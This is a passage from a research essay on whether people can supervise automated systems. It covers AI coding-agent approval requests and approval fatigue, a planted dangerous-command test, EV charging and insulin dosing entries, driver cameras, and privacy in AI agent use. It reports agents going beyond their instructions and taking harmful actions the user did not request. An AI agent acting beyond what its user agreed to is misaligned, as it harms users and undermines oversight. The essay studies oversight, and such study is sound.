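An AI agent that asks for permission avoids several of these difficulties. It stops before a particular action and waits, so the user doesn't have to watch a screen for rare faults or react within seconds. It should therefore be among the easiest systems for people to supervise.

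The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the company's findings from early 2026. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

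Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind these figures, cautions that part of the increase may simply reflect people changing a setting to suit themselves, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. The study also found that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over time, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

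However, interrupting the agent still requires some watching. Most of its uninterrupted runs are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But Anthropic found that the length only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Supervising a run that long from start to finish would require more than the half hour of attention that Bainbridge considered possible for a display where little happens.

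Claude Code users who keep the approval requests grant most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests. About half of those who used the agent from a command line had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Some 62% had either switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

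### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate may mean that users have stopped reading, or that the agent seldom proposes anything objectionable. The rate alone does not show which. To illustrate, each of the invented users below answers 1,000 requests and approves 970. A "bad" request is one the user would refuse after careful thought.

| User | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
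|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tired, with a poor agent | 220 | 30 | 0 |
| Refusing at random | 30 | 1 | 29 |

The first user makes no mistakes, the second lets through 190 bad requests, and the third's supervision makes no difference. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what share of the bad requests and what share of the good requests each user refuses.

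Requests in ordinary use aren't marked as good or bad, so researchers can plant some that are known to be bad, or ask rested experts to judge a random sample without seeing what the user decided. They can also check whether users catch fewer planted requests later in a session. Fatigue would cause a decline like this, while a well-behaved agent would lead to a high approval rate without that decline. How long users take to answer is also useful evidence, though a quick answer to a familiar, harmless command may be sensible.

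In a test of the first kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This points to fatigue, at least in the testers.

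The automatic filter that now replaces most approval requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 that the filter allowed. Requiring their approval for every command as well would have raised the total to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

The test has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also ran the test while preparing to make the filter the default, so it had an interest in the result. A fuller test would use people's own projects and count the harmless requests they refused. Still, even tripling the human figure of 13.6% would leave it well below the filter's 89%.

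Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Among sessions its safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter.

People may click through requests because most are harmless, not because they are lazy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects similar figures from other fields. In one survey, computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said that 83% were false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. Staff reasonably learn to ignore the kinds of alert that are almost always harmless, but they can then miss a real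 one.

Conklin and colleagues suggest making operators periodically review a sample of cases to stay in practice, but they have not tested the idea. Planting false requests in everyday use might also keep people alert. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it.

### Which decisions are worth a person's attention

The same people who approve almost every command reject plans far more often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. This shows that users don't automatically approve whatever a machine asks them to, but it doesn't prove that they judge plans well. Plans may be worse than individual commands, and rejecting one may be a convenient way to ask for changes. Plans also arrive less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants done, which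 the user knows better than anyone.

The automatic filter is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the filter missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the code's history. Anthropic concedes that the filter is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

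Carefully reviewing everything takes a lot of time and effort, though. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the system's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or concentrating on borderline cases. Bainbridge had reported an older experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

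The evidence is against relying on human control at the moment of action when it requires hours of watching or a long series of similar approvals. The findings on vigilance, the drivers who came to behave like passengers, and the decline among Anthropic's testers all support this, although none is conclusive alone. The evidence is more favorable when a person has few decisions to make, enough time for each, and knowledge that the machine lacks. Drivers take over when a car brakes for no reason, and users reject plans. This supports keeping a human decision at certain points, such as before an agent changes a company's live database, but not at every step.

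How often people fail at supervision also affects who deserves the blame. Suppose a user approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones. The user could have refused, and the command was on the screen. But if about 95% of people would have made the same mistake, it is hard to call this user unusually careless. A company that has measured the failure rate and still relies on the approval request understands the risk better than the user does, so it bears more of the responsibility.

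## Whether users will enter the information a system needs: car charging and insulin dosing

Some systems need information that only the user has, such as when they will next need the car or what they are about to eat. This information helps only if the user enters it, usually when they would rather be doing something else. Electric car charging and insulin dosing are good tests of whether people will enter it, because researchers can compare the entries with what happened next and measure their effect on the result.

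### What a charging system has to know

Alexeenko and Bitar (2021), in *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, studied 34 owners in New York State whose cars stayed plugged in at home for 11 hours on average but drew power for only 2. A smart charging system uses the spare hours to delay or slow charging, so that the car charges when electricity is cheap, wind or sunshine is plentiful, or the neighbours are using little power.

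The system therefore needs to know when the driver will leave and how much energy the car needs by then. Alexeenko and Bitar measure a driver's flexibility as slack:

*s* = *d* − *E*/*R*

Here *d* is the number of hours until the deadline, *E* is the energy requested in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and *R* is the car's maximum charging rate in kilowatts.

Suppose a driver plugs in at 6 pm, needs 20 kWh and will leave at 7 am. At 5 kW the charging takes 4 hours, leaving 9 hours of slack. If cheap power starts at midnight, the system can do all the charging at the cheap rate. If the driver enters a departure time of 2 am to be safe, only two of the four hours can be cheap, and if they enter midnight, none can. Asking for too much energy also reduces the slack, since 40 kWh would take 8 hours.

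Accurate information can greatly reduce the electrical capacity needed for car charging. *ACN-Data* (Lee, Li and Low, 2019) analysed records from two workplace car parks in California, at the university Caltech and at JPL, a nearby research laboratory. With ideal scheduling, 60 kilowatts of capacity would have met the demand at Caltech on every day in the records, compared with only 22% of days without scheduling. The calculation assumes that the operator knew every arrival and departure in advance, so it gives an upper limit on what drivers' real entries could achieve.

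### What drivers entered

Drivers at the two sites scanned a code on the charger and entered their departure time and the energy they wanted in an app. Lee and colleagues compared these entries with what the drivers did in December 2018, and with two predictions based on each driver's past sessions. The first prediction was the driver's average, and the second came from a statistical model that also used the time of arrival. The table gives the average errors.

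| Source of the estimate | Caltech: length of stay | Caltech: energy | JPL: length of stay | JPL: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's entry | 25.8% | 27.6% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
| Driver's past average | 20.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Statistical model | 15.9% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 12.7% |

The error is the gap between the estimate and the true value, divided by the sum of the two. For an 8-hour stay, a driver who entered 4.7 hours would make an error of 25.8%, and the model's error of 15.9% would mean an estimate of 5.8 hours.

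Drivers predicted their own behaviour less accurately than an average of their past sessions did. Lee and colleagues partly attribute this to a lack of incentives. Both sites charged a fixed price per kWh, so a driver gained nothing by giving an honest departure time. Alexeenko and Bitar note that drivers in this project often entered times several hours too early.

Drivers could also skip the app, and the system then used default values. Until November 2018, a car at Caltech without an entry typically got 14 kWh over 12 hours. From then on, both sites cut off such sessions after 30 minutes. The poor entries in the table date from after this change, which suggests that people who have to fill in a form won't necessarily do it carefully.

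The comparison is somewhat unfair to the drivers. It covered only people who had charged more than 20 times in two months, whose habits are easier to predict than a visitor's. It also counted early and late errors equally, although a car that is ready an hour early causes no trouble, while a prediction that is an hour too late can leave the driver short of charge. A model based on habits will also miss unusual departures, such as leaving at noon for the dentist, which is when the driver's own entry is most useful.

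### Why drivers pad their entries

Drivers tend to charge earlier and take more electricity than they need. Pelka, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *To charge or not to charge?*, attribute this to unpredictable trips, the comfort of not having to plan ahead and the fear of running out of charge.

Padding can be rational. In Alexeenko and Bitar's pilot, drivers earned a discount that rose steadily with slack, up to 4.3 cents per kWh for 10 hours. For a 20 kWh charge, each extra hour was worth 8.6 cents. Suppose a driver would pay $20, an invented figure, to avoid being caught without enough charge. An extra hour of slack is then worth giving only if it raises the chance of being caught by less than 0.43 percentage points, or about 1 in 230. Few people know their plans that precisely. Many people also dislike a loss 2 to 2.5 times as much as they enjoy an equal gain, according to research cited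 by Pelka and colleagues, which would make them more cautious still.

Drivers in many smart charging schemes can protect themselves against having too little charge by asking for a fuller battery or by limiting how long the operator can delay charging. In simulations of German households, Pelka and colleagues found that relaxing only one of these settings saved less money than relaxing both, because the setting left strict partly cancelled the benefit. For example, a driver who lets the operator choose the hours but still insists on a nearly full battery every morning gives the operator less flexibility than it seems.

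### Paying people to be flexible

The New York pilot was designed to reward drivers for giving honest deadlines. For fifteen months from March 2020, drivers who plugged in could choose a deadline from a menu, with a bigger discount for a later one, or opt out and charge at full speed. They could also save their usual preferences instead of entering them each time.

They chose managed charging in about 60% of sessions, a share that stayed fairly steady through the pandemic. Whether they opted out depended largely on how much slack they turned out to have. They accepted managed charging about 10% of the time when they had less than an hour of slack, and about 80% of the time when they had 7 to 18 hours. Most of those who opted out had little flexibility to offer. On the median day, unmanaged charging would have raised peak demand by 6%, while managed charging did not raise it.

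That still leaves roughly one session in five in which a driver had at least seven hours to spare and declined. The researchers could measure slack only afterwards, so some of these drivers may have thought they might need the car and then stayed at home. The participants were also volunteers, and all were offered both the discount and the saved preferences, so it is unclear from the pilot which of the two kept people involved.

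Paying users for flexibility does not help those who have none to offer. IIIEE's *Requesting control and flexibility*, a Swedish study of managed charging at public stations, combined 27 interviews with three surveys, the largest of 1,428 people. Users liked the idea but associated it with uncertainty and anxiety. They were willing to give up some control, but how flexible they could be depended on their working patterns, finances and access to chargers. A nurse on changing shifts may be unable to promise a departure time, while an office worker can do so easily, and a scheme that pays for flexibility would then pay the office worker more.

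*CONSENT* (Sen, Talusan and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking for smaller concessions. The driver enters a departure time and a battery level, and the system offers a few priced alternatives. One might allow a change of up to 30 minutes in departure and 6.25 percentage points of charge, and another up to 105 minutes and 20 points. The driver can also keep the original request or charge elsewhere. Each alternative's price depends on how much the building expects to save from it. Sen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a driver cannot gain by claiming to need an earlier departure or a fuller battery than they really want.

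They tested the scheme in simulations using records from a commercial building in California and a survey of 28 people at a university. In the simulations, 22% of drivers did not charge at the building, compared with 35% under an earlier kind of menu, and the average price fell from 15.7 to 13.8 cents per kWh. The building's costs were almost the same. However, no real driver has yet turned down one of these offers, and 28 people are a small sample for predicting who would. The proof also deals with bluffing, whereas much padding comes from worry. Worried drivers may keep padding, but they can at least see from the prices how much it costs them.

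### When the driver does nothing

Operators could also ask drivers for less information if they could predict how long a car will stay plugged in. In *Predictability of electric vehicle charging*, Kreft, Brudermueller and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this for 267 British cars charging at home. Their best model was wrong by 202% on average, but the error fell to 15% when they trained and tested it only on overnight sessions.

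These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because a guess of ten hours for a one-hour stop counts as an error of 900%. In hours, the average error fell from 5.5 to about 4. But most overnight sessions need only 10% to 20% of the time for charging, so the car can easily finish charging early. Kreft and colleagues therefore suggest that a home charger should assume the car is staying overnight unless the driver says otherwise. Since 64% of the sessions lasted overnight, most drivers would usually have nothing to enter.

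*Who's in Charge of Charging?* (Kühne, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2023) tested such defaults by asking 91 people to imagine that keeping their car plugged in for longer would use more of their own solar power. For some participants, a charging assistant suggested two later finishing times. For the others, it extended the session automatically and gave them a limited time to veto this. People facing the automatic extension were much more likely to end up with a later finish, although the researchers had predicted that less automation would produce more cooperation. The regression coefficient implies that the odds of a later finish were about 16 times as high with the automatic extension.

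Kühne and colleagues suggest that people may not care to share in charging a car because it is less enjoyable than driving. That is plausible, but inertia would produce the same result. In the automatic version, doing nothing meant accepting the extension, so the experiment cannot distinguish agreement from indifference. Participants did not rate the automatic assistant as more cooperative, and they felt they had less power over the situation. They were also only imagining an evening with friends, and people might veto the extension more often before an urgent appointment.

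Defaults save effort, and a driver who knows about the veto and can easily use it keeps some control. But whoever sets the default chooses for everyone who does not respond, and should take responsibility for that choice. Entering detailed plans takes effort and may also raise the privacy concerns that Günther, Kämpfe and Krems (2024) discuss in *The Role of Users’ Privacy Concerns*.

### Why insulin pumps need to know about meals

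A wrong entry in a charging app usually loses the driver money or causes inconvenience, but a wrong entry in an insulin pump affects the user's health. Pump users also have to make entries far more often. Most insulin pumps that automate dosing are "hybrid" systems. A program adjusts the background supply of insulin every few minutes and sometimes adds a correction dose, but the wearer still has to enter meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to catch up with the rise in blood sugar after eating.

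The usual method is carbohydrate counting. The wearer estimates the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, and the pump divides this by a personal ratio to get the dose. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. A dose that is too small leaves glucose high for hours, and one that is too large can push it dangerously low.

Trials mostly measure "time in range", the percentage of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre. The usual goal is more than 70%, and researchers generally regard a difference of 5 percentage points as medically meaningful.

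Blood glucose can be poorly controlled when a user forgets to announce a meal. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults ate a standard meal in hospital without a meal dose, while a commercial program adjusted their insulin. Over eight hours, the 17 people analysed spent only 40% of the time in the target glucose range with standard insulin and 49% with a faster-acting insulin, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not test an announced meal, so it does not show how much of the time out of range was due to the missing entry.

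In daily life, people often miss entries. *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents* describes missed and late meal doses as very common, especially among adolescents. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, which reviews programs designed to work without entries, notes that people who do make them often get them wrong.

### Counting grams or choosing a size

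*Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery in youth* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) tested whether counting carbohydrates is worth the effort. Forty-three people aged 12 to 20 completed two three-month periods with the same pump. In one period they entered grams of carbohydrate, and in the other they tapped one of four icons, for a snack or a small, medium or large meal. The researchers had matched the icons to each person's usual eating.

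Time in range was 70.7% with counting and 69.9% with the icons. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.6 points, and the data were compatible with the icons causing anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.1.

One reason may be that participants did not count carbohydrates very precisely. In a picture quiz at the start, they misjudged the carbohydrate in a dish by 23 grams on average, mostly by guessing too low. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, that is an error of more than two units. The pump also compensated for the rougher entries, delivering about 3 units more background insulin a day when participants used the icons.

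A 2023 trial by Petrovski and colleagues found a larger difference. Adolescents using another pump either counted carbohydrates or chose one of three personalized fixed amounts. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, they spent an average of 80.3% of the time in range with counting and 73.5% with fixed amounts, a gap of 6.8 points. Perhaps these adolescents counted more accurately than the Swiss participants, or their pump compensated less well for rough entries. Even so, 67% of those using fixed amounts reached the recommended target, which is a good result for teenagers who would otherwise stop entering meals.

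The bionic pancreas, sold as the iLet, does not accept carbohydrate amounts in grams. It starts from the wearer's body weight, and at each meal the wearer indicates only whether it is usual, larger or smaller for that time of day. Its main trial, published in 2022, included over 200 people aged 6 to 79. *Closed-loop systems* reports that users' blood glucose was in the target range 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the control group. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* gives a starting figure of 51% for 219 participants. The control group kept its existing treatment, which for some was injections, so the 11-point gap measures the benefit of the whole system and does not show what users lost by not counting carbohydrates.

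### Trials without meal announcements

In the most recent trials, users do not enter meals at all. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on open-source programs that people with diabetes and their families began writing themselves. These programs give frequent small doses of insulin as soon as glucose rises unexpectedly. As of January 2026, regulators had not cleared any commercial system for use without meal entries.

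The longest trial, CLOSE-IT, enrolled adults aged 18 to 70. All announced meals for 12 weeks, then half stopped announcing them for the next 12. In preliminary results presented in 2025, time in range was 66% for those who had stopped and 69% for those who continued. The adjusted gap of 2.2 points met the trial's standard for "no worse". But the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so the trial does not rule out a loss of more than 5 points, the amount considered medically meaningful.

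In Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days entering the grams of carbohydrate in their meals, three days entering only a rough description of each meal, and three days entering nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions, but the trial was too small and too short to detect a modest difference.

The trials that compared different amounts of information on the same pump are the most useful for judging what an entry is worth:

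| Trial | Less information | More information | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrovski and colleagues | Three fixed amounts: 73.5% | Grams: 80.3% | 6.8 |
| Laesser and colleagues | Four meal sizes: 69.9% | Grams: 70.7% | 0.6 (adjusted) |
| CLOSE-IT | No announcement: 66% | Announcement: 69% | 2.2 (adjusted) |

Two other trials compared systems that need less information with older treatment, so they provide little evidence about the value of the information. In one, described by Lal and colleagues, 32 adults entered every meal as 50 grams and spent 79% of the time in range, compared with 73% when they managed without automation. In the other, 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis used a fully automatic system. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that they spent 53% of the time in range, compared with 38% on their usual insulin, and that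 most said they spent less time managing their diabetes. The comparison with older treatment may be more relevant for people who would not have counted carbohydrates anyway.

### How much an entry is worth

In both charging and dosing, a rough entry seems to provide much of the benefit. A yes-or-no answer about whether the car is staying overnight separates most of the flexible charging sessions from the rest. Choosing a meal size gave nearly the same result as counting carbohydrates in one trial and a clearly worse result in another. Whether exact entries are worthwhile therefore depends on the person and the pump. Someone who counts accurately and does not mind counting may gain several points from it.

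Better software evidently makes an insulin-dosing system depend less on its user's entries, as better predictions do in car charging. When users of one commercial program did not enter a meal, their glucose was out of range for more than half of an eight-hour session. Adults whose program was built to handle unentered meals lost about two percentage points of time in range over 12 weeks. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers only the hours around one meal.

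How often people have to enter the information also matters. Participants in Laesser and colleagues' trial gave themselves about 3.5 meal and correction doses a day, or nearly 1,300 a year. At that rate, saving a few seconds each time is worthwhile. Drivers in the New York pilot plugged in about three times a week before the pandemic, and those with regular habits could save their settings and leave them unchanged.

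Drivers and pump wearers also have reasons to err in different directions. Drivers protect themselves by asking for more charge than they need, and sooner than they need it. A pump wearer who overstates a meal risks dangerously low glucose, so a cautious wearer would enter too little. The underestimates in the Swiss quiz were more likely misjudgements than caution, because no insulin dose depended on the answers.

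A padded entry is a problem for the view that a system should respond to its user's reasons. If a driver enters a 2 am departure but leaves at 7, the charger has responded correctly to the stated deadline but wasted five hours of slack. Software can't fully solve this by ignoring such entries, because some drivers who enter 2 am do have to leave then.

Removing an entry can also shift work to other tasks, such as tuning settings. Lal and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the open-source project OpenAPS, acknowledge that its program has more adjustable settings than any other insulin system and that few specialists know how to tune them well. Once someone has tuned them, daily use can be simpler than with most commercial pumps, although the wearer still has to report exercise and deal with faulty equipment. At each meal, the wearer can count carbohydrates, enter a rough estimate or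 enter nothing.

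## Whether users will let a system observe them

A system can often learn by observation what its user would otherwise have to type. A charger with a record of a driver's past departures can predict the next one, often better than the driver can. An AI agent with access to a user's mailbox can find a flight number without anyone entering it. Observation requires almost no effort from the user, but it reduces privacy because it usually reveals more than an answer would. A driver who types "7 am" discloses one fact and knows what it is. If the charger works out the same time from the location of the driver's phone, it also receives a record of where the driver sleeps, works and sees a doctor.

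*Maximizing Smart Charging of EVs* (Marxen, Chemudupaty and colleagues, 2023) cites research on how connected devices differ from websites. The devices tend to be always on, give users little control over the flow of data, need unrestricted access to work fully, and reach into physical space. People may therefore resist observation for a different reason than they resist forms, which they skip to save time. Someone who refuses to share their location may be willing to spend time typing instead.

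AI agents add another difficulty because the user and the agent may not see the same thing. *PrivWeb* points out that an agent working in a browser often reads the code behind a web page, which can contain personal information that never appears on the screen.

### How a car watches its driver

In a conventional car, the driver's steering gives some indication of whether they are awake and paying attention. Most of that evidence disappears when the car steers itself, and a sensor in the wheel can detect the driver's hands but not their attention. Manufacturers therefore point a camera at the driver's face.

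The camera usually uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software locates the eyes, nose and mouth in each image, estimates the angle of the head and the direction of the gaze, and works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or their lap. If the eyes stay off the road too long, the car gives a warning. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time the eyelids are at least 80% closed. A driver whose eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds in a minute scores 15%.

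Cars that drive themselves for longer stretches also need this information to establish whether the driver is ready to take over before they hand back control. *Surveillance and privacy* (Jannusch, David-Spickermann and colleagues, 2021) analyses an EU-funded project that combined cameras facing the road with cameras facing the driver. To check that the driver is ready, the cameras constantly monitor the driver's face and posture.

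The car needs to keep very little of this. It can reduce each image to a few numbers, such as a head angle, and delete the image at once. But the same hardware could reveal much more. Jannusch and colleagues expected that mass-produced cars would soon detect alcohol or drug use and underlying medical problems as well as tiredness. Combined with the view of the road, the data could also show how aggressively a person drives and how readily they break the law. Insurers already set individual premiums using devices that record braking and acceleration, and people often call these devices spies.

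Jannusch and colleagues assess such monitoring using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity". On this view, privacy requires that information flow in ways that suit the setting in which it arose, but not that people control every use of their information. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. Data about a driver's gaze may properly go to the system that decides when to hand back control, but sending it to an advertiser would need a separate justification. Jannusch and colleagues conclude that the cameras can respect privacy if the law strongly regulates where the data goes.

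### European and American rules

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires drowsiness warnings in all new cars and, since July 2026, distraction warnings too. These systems may not continuously record or retain data beyond what they need for their purpose within a "closed-loop system". They must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties may never have access to it.

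The rule covers the two warning systems, not every camera in a car. If a camera recognises the driver's face to load their seat settings, general data protection law applies, and a company may be able to ask the driver to consent to wider uses of the data. Many drivers will not notice the difference between such a camera and the warning systems.

Deleting the data also makes it harder to determine who was responsible for a crash. A record of the driver's gaze could help show whether they were supervising the car. It might support blaming the driver, or it might show that they were watching the road and the car gave them no time to react. The European rule protects drivers from having this data used against them, but it also deprives them of evidence in their favour.

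In the United States, the argument is about a more forceful system. Under a 2021 law, the federal road safety agency must require new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver and can prevent or limit driving. Passive detection requires no action from the driver, such as blowing into a tube. The technology could monitor how a person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or do both. The agency asked for public comments in early 2024 and missed its deadline that November.

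Supporters point to drunk-driving deaths, and the law cites an estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 a year. Opponents call it a "kill switch" and fear that the government or others could use it to track drivers or stop their cars. The House of Representatives rejected attempts to block its funding in November 2023 and January 2026. The law does not provide for anyone to switch off a car remotely, but it also lacks a limit on data like the European one. Such a limit would answer part of the objection, but it would not satisfy people who don't want a car to assess whether they are fit to drive at all.

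### Telling drivers what a car could infer

Drivers can weigh the loss of privacy only if they know what a system could find out. Cai and Xiong's *Effects of Knowledge and Experience on Privacy Decision-Making* describes a 2017 survey of 302 people about self-driving cars. Most understood that the cars could gather detailed information about their surroundings to navigate. Fewer than half thought it likely that anyone would use that information to identify or track people, and they were less comfortable with such uses.

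Cai and Xiong then tested what happens when people learn more. In August 2020 they recruited American car owners online and kept 381 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Participants read about eight features of a connected self-driving car and said whether they would share the data each feature needed. Four features were for safety or security, such as tracking nearby vehicles, and four were for convenience, such as recommending music from the driver's playlists.

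One group only made these decisions. A second group first chose from a list what else a company could infer from the data. A playlist, for instance, can reveal a listener's mood, age and personality. A third group did the same and then saw the correct answers. At the end, everyone considered, without a list, a feature that would measure the driver's heart rate and temperature for health reasons. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed to share their data.

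| Group | Safety or security | Convenience | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 88% | 60% | 41% |
| List only | 80% | 56% | 52% |
| List and correct answers | 76% | 57% | 59% |

Seeing the answers reduced sharing for safety and security from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of those who would have agreed apparently changed their minds. It made no clear difference to sharing for convenience, perhaps because most people who were wary of convenience features had already refused. Choosing from the list without seeing the answers had no reliable effect on sharing.

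All three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, including the people who knew least about what a company could infer. A driver's confidence is therefore a poor sign that their consent is informed.

For health data the result was reversed, and the best-informed group was the most willing to share. Cai and Xiong suggest that these participants had come to expect a warning and took its absence to mean little risk. Alternatively, what they had learned may have eased their fears about health data in particular. If the first explanation is right, a product that warns users about some kinds of data may make other kinds look safer than they are.

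Participants were also more willing to share data about other road users than about themselves. Pedestrians and cyclists lose some privacy when a car films them, but only the car's owner is asked for permission.

People who often used both connected features and driver assistance agreed to share in 76% of cases, compared with 61% for those with little experience of either. Familiarity may reduce worry, but people who dislike data collection may also avoid these features. Because the cars were imaginary, participants gave up no data by agreeing and lost no features by refusing.

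### Charging records, locations and calendars

In the Luxembourg study, Marxen and colleagues asked 479 people about sharing three kinds of data that would help an energy supplier predict when they need their car. Most would share their charging history. They were ambivalent about sharing their phone's location, and most said they would never share their calendar.

The calendar may be the most useful of the three because it shows the unusual trips that a charging history misses. Drivers who will not share it still have to enter those trips by hand.

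When Marxen and colleagues offered concrete payments, participants were willing to share all three kinds of data, and the amount they asked for depended on how sensitive the data were. So at least some of those who said "never" seem to have meant that they would not share data for free. But the prices participants named in the survey were not binding, and a very high price may be a way of refusing. A supplier also has to pay less for the data than the extra flexibility is worth, which would be hardest for calendar data if drivers ask the most for it.

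*Engaging Consumers for Flexibility Provision*, a doctoral thesis (Marxen, 2024), reports that people who consider letting a supplier control their appliances fear that their data will fall into the wrong hands, or that an outside company will learn their routines and when they are at home. *The Role of Gender in Data Sharing for Smart Charging* (Marxen, Frank and Fridgen) analysed 383 survey responses and found that gender significantly influenced people's decisions to share data.

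Günther and colleagues studied whether such worries affect willingness to use smart charging. Their 103 participants in Germany, about half of whom had experience with electric cars, were more concerned about disclosing data for smart charging than for ordinary charging, both at home and in public. The 33 most concerned participants also rated particular risks, ranking unauthorised access to their data highest and loss of the data lowest.

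Participants who worried more about disclosure were less willing to use smart charging, but the relationship was weak. Concern about disclosure and experience with electric cars together explained only about 7.5% of the variation in willingness. The researchers recruited through a university mailing list and an electric-car newsletter and measured intentions, so the result doesn't show how many drivers would stay away. It does suggest that many people would still have other reasons to hesitate if a supplier removed every privacy worry.

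### What people let AI agents see and do

An AI agent may need access to far more of a person's life than a charger does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. For nine tasks, each from a different area of life, respondents said how much of the work an agent should do and how concerned they were about privacy. The table shows the averages for six of these areas. Privacy concern runs from 1 to 5, and the agent's desired share of the work from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

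| Area | Privacy concern | Share for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 |
| Physical health | 3.16 | 1.95 |
| Workplace | 3.09 | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 |

Wheeler and colleagues found that people were equally concerned about privacy in personal finance and mental health, but would delegate noticeably more of their finances. Creative work raised little privacy concern, yet people wanted to keep about as much of it for themselves as of their medical tasks. After the researchers controlled for other factors, privacy concern had almost no relationship with how much people would delegate. Trust in the agent had by far the strongest relationship. A one-point increase in trust was associated with an increase of about half a point in the share of work people would delegate.

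Privacy may still matter to people despite this result. Someone who suspects an agent of leaking their data will probably trust it less. The analysis holds trust constant, so it excludes any effect that privacy concern has through trust. The participants were also mostly favourable to AI, and people who avoid it for privacy reasons were not eligible.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to actual behaviour in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 in which people described using it or trying to, and used a language model to classify the posts by what mattered to the writer.

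In posts about what the agent could do independently, users kept giving it more access. One was getting it a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital". But roughly a tenth of all the posts were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access, including worries about privacy and security. These users mostly described the access itself as the risk, before any harm had occurred. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another ran it on a rented server so it could not see their files.

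These users typically set limits when they installed the agent, and the useful work they described took place within those limits. This protects privacy with fairly little effort, since the user decides once and doesn't have to watch what the agent opens afterwards. But it requires some technical knowledge. One user warned that the default settings left the agent's controls open to anyone who found the computer's internet address.

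The posts show that both attitudes exist, but not how common they are. One person can write many posts, and people who decided against installing the agent had less reason to write any.

### Fine control and its burden

*PrivWeb* tested whether a tool could give people control over what an agent sees without tiring them. The researchers first interviewed 15 agent users in China, 14 of them men. Some already protected themselves by browsing in incognito mode, entering fake data or keeping the agent on a separate computer. The interviewees wanted a say over sensitive matters such as screenshots and payments, but had little interest in managing every step.

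The tool therefore hides personal information from the agent by default. If a page contains financial details, an identity number, an online account or an email address, the agent stops until the user allows or denies access. For less sensitive information, such as a name or postal address, the tool shows a notice and the agent carries on.

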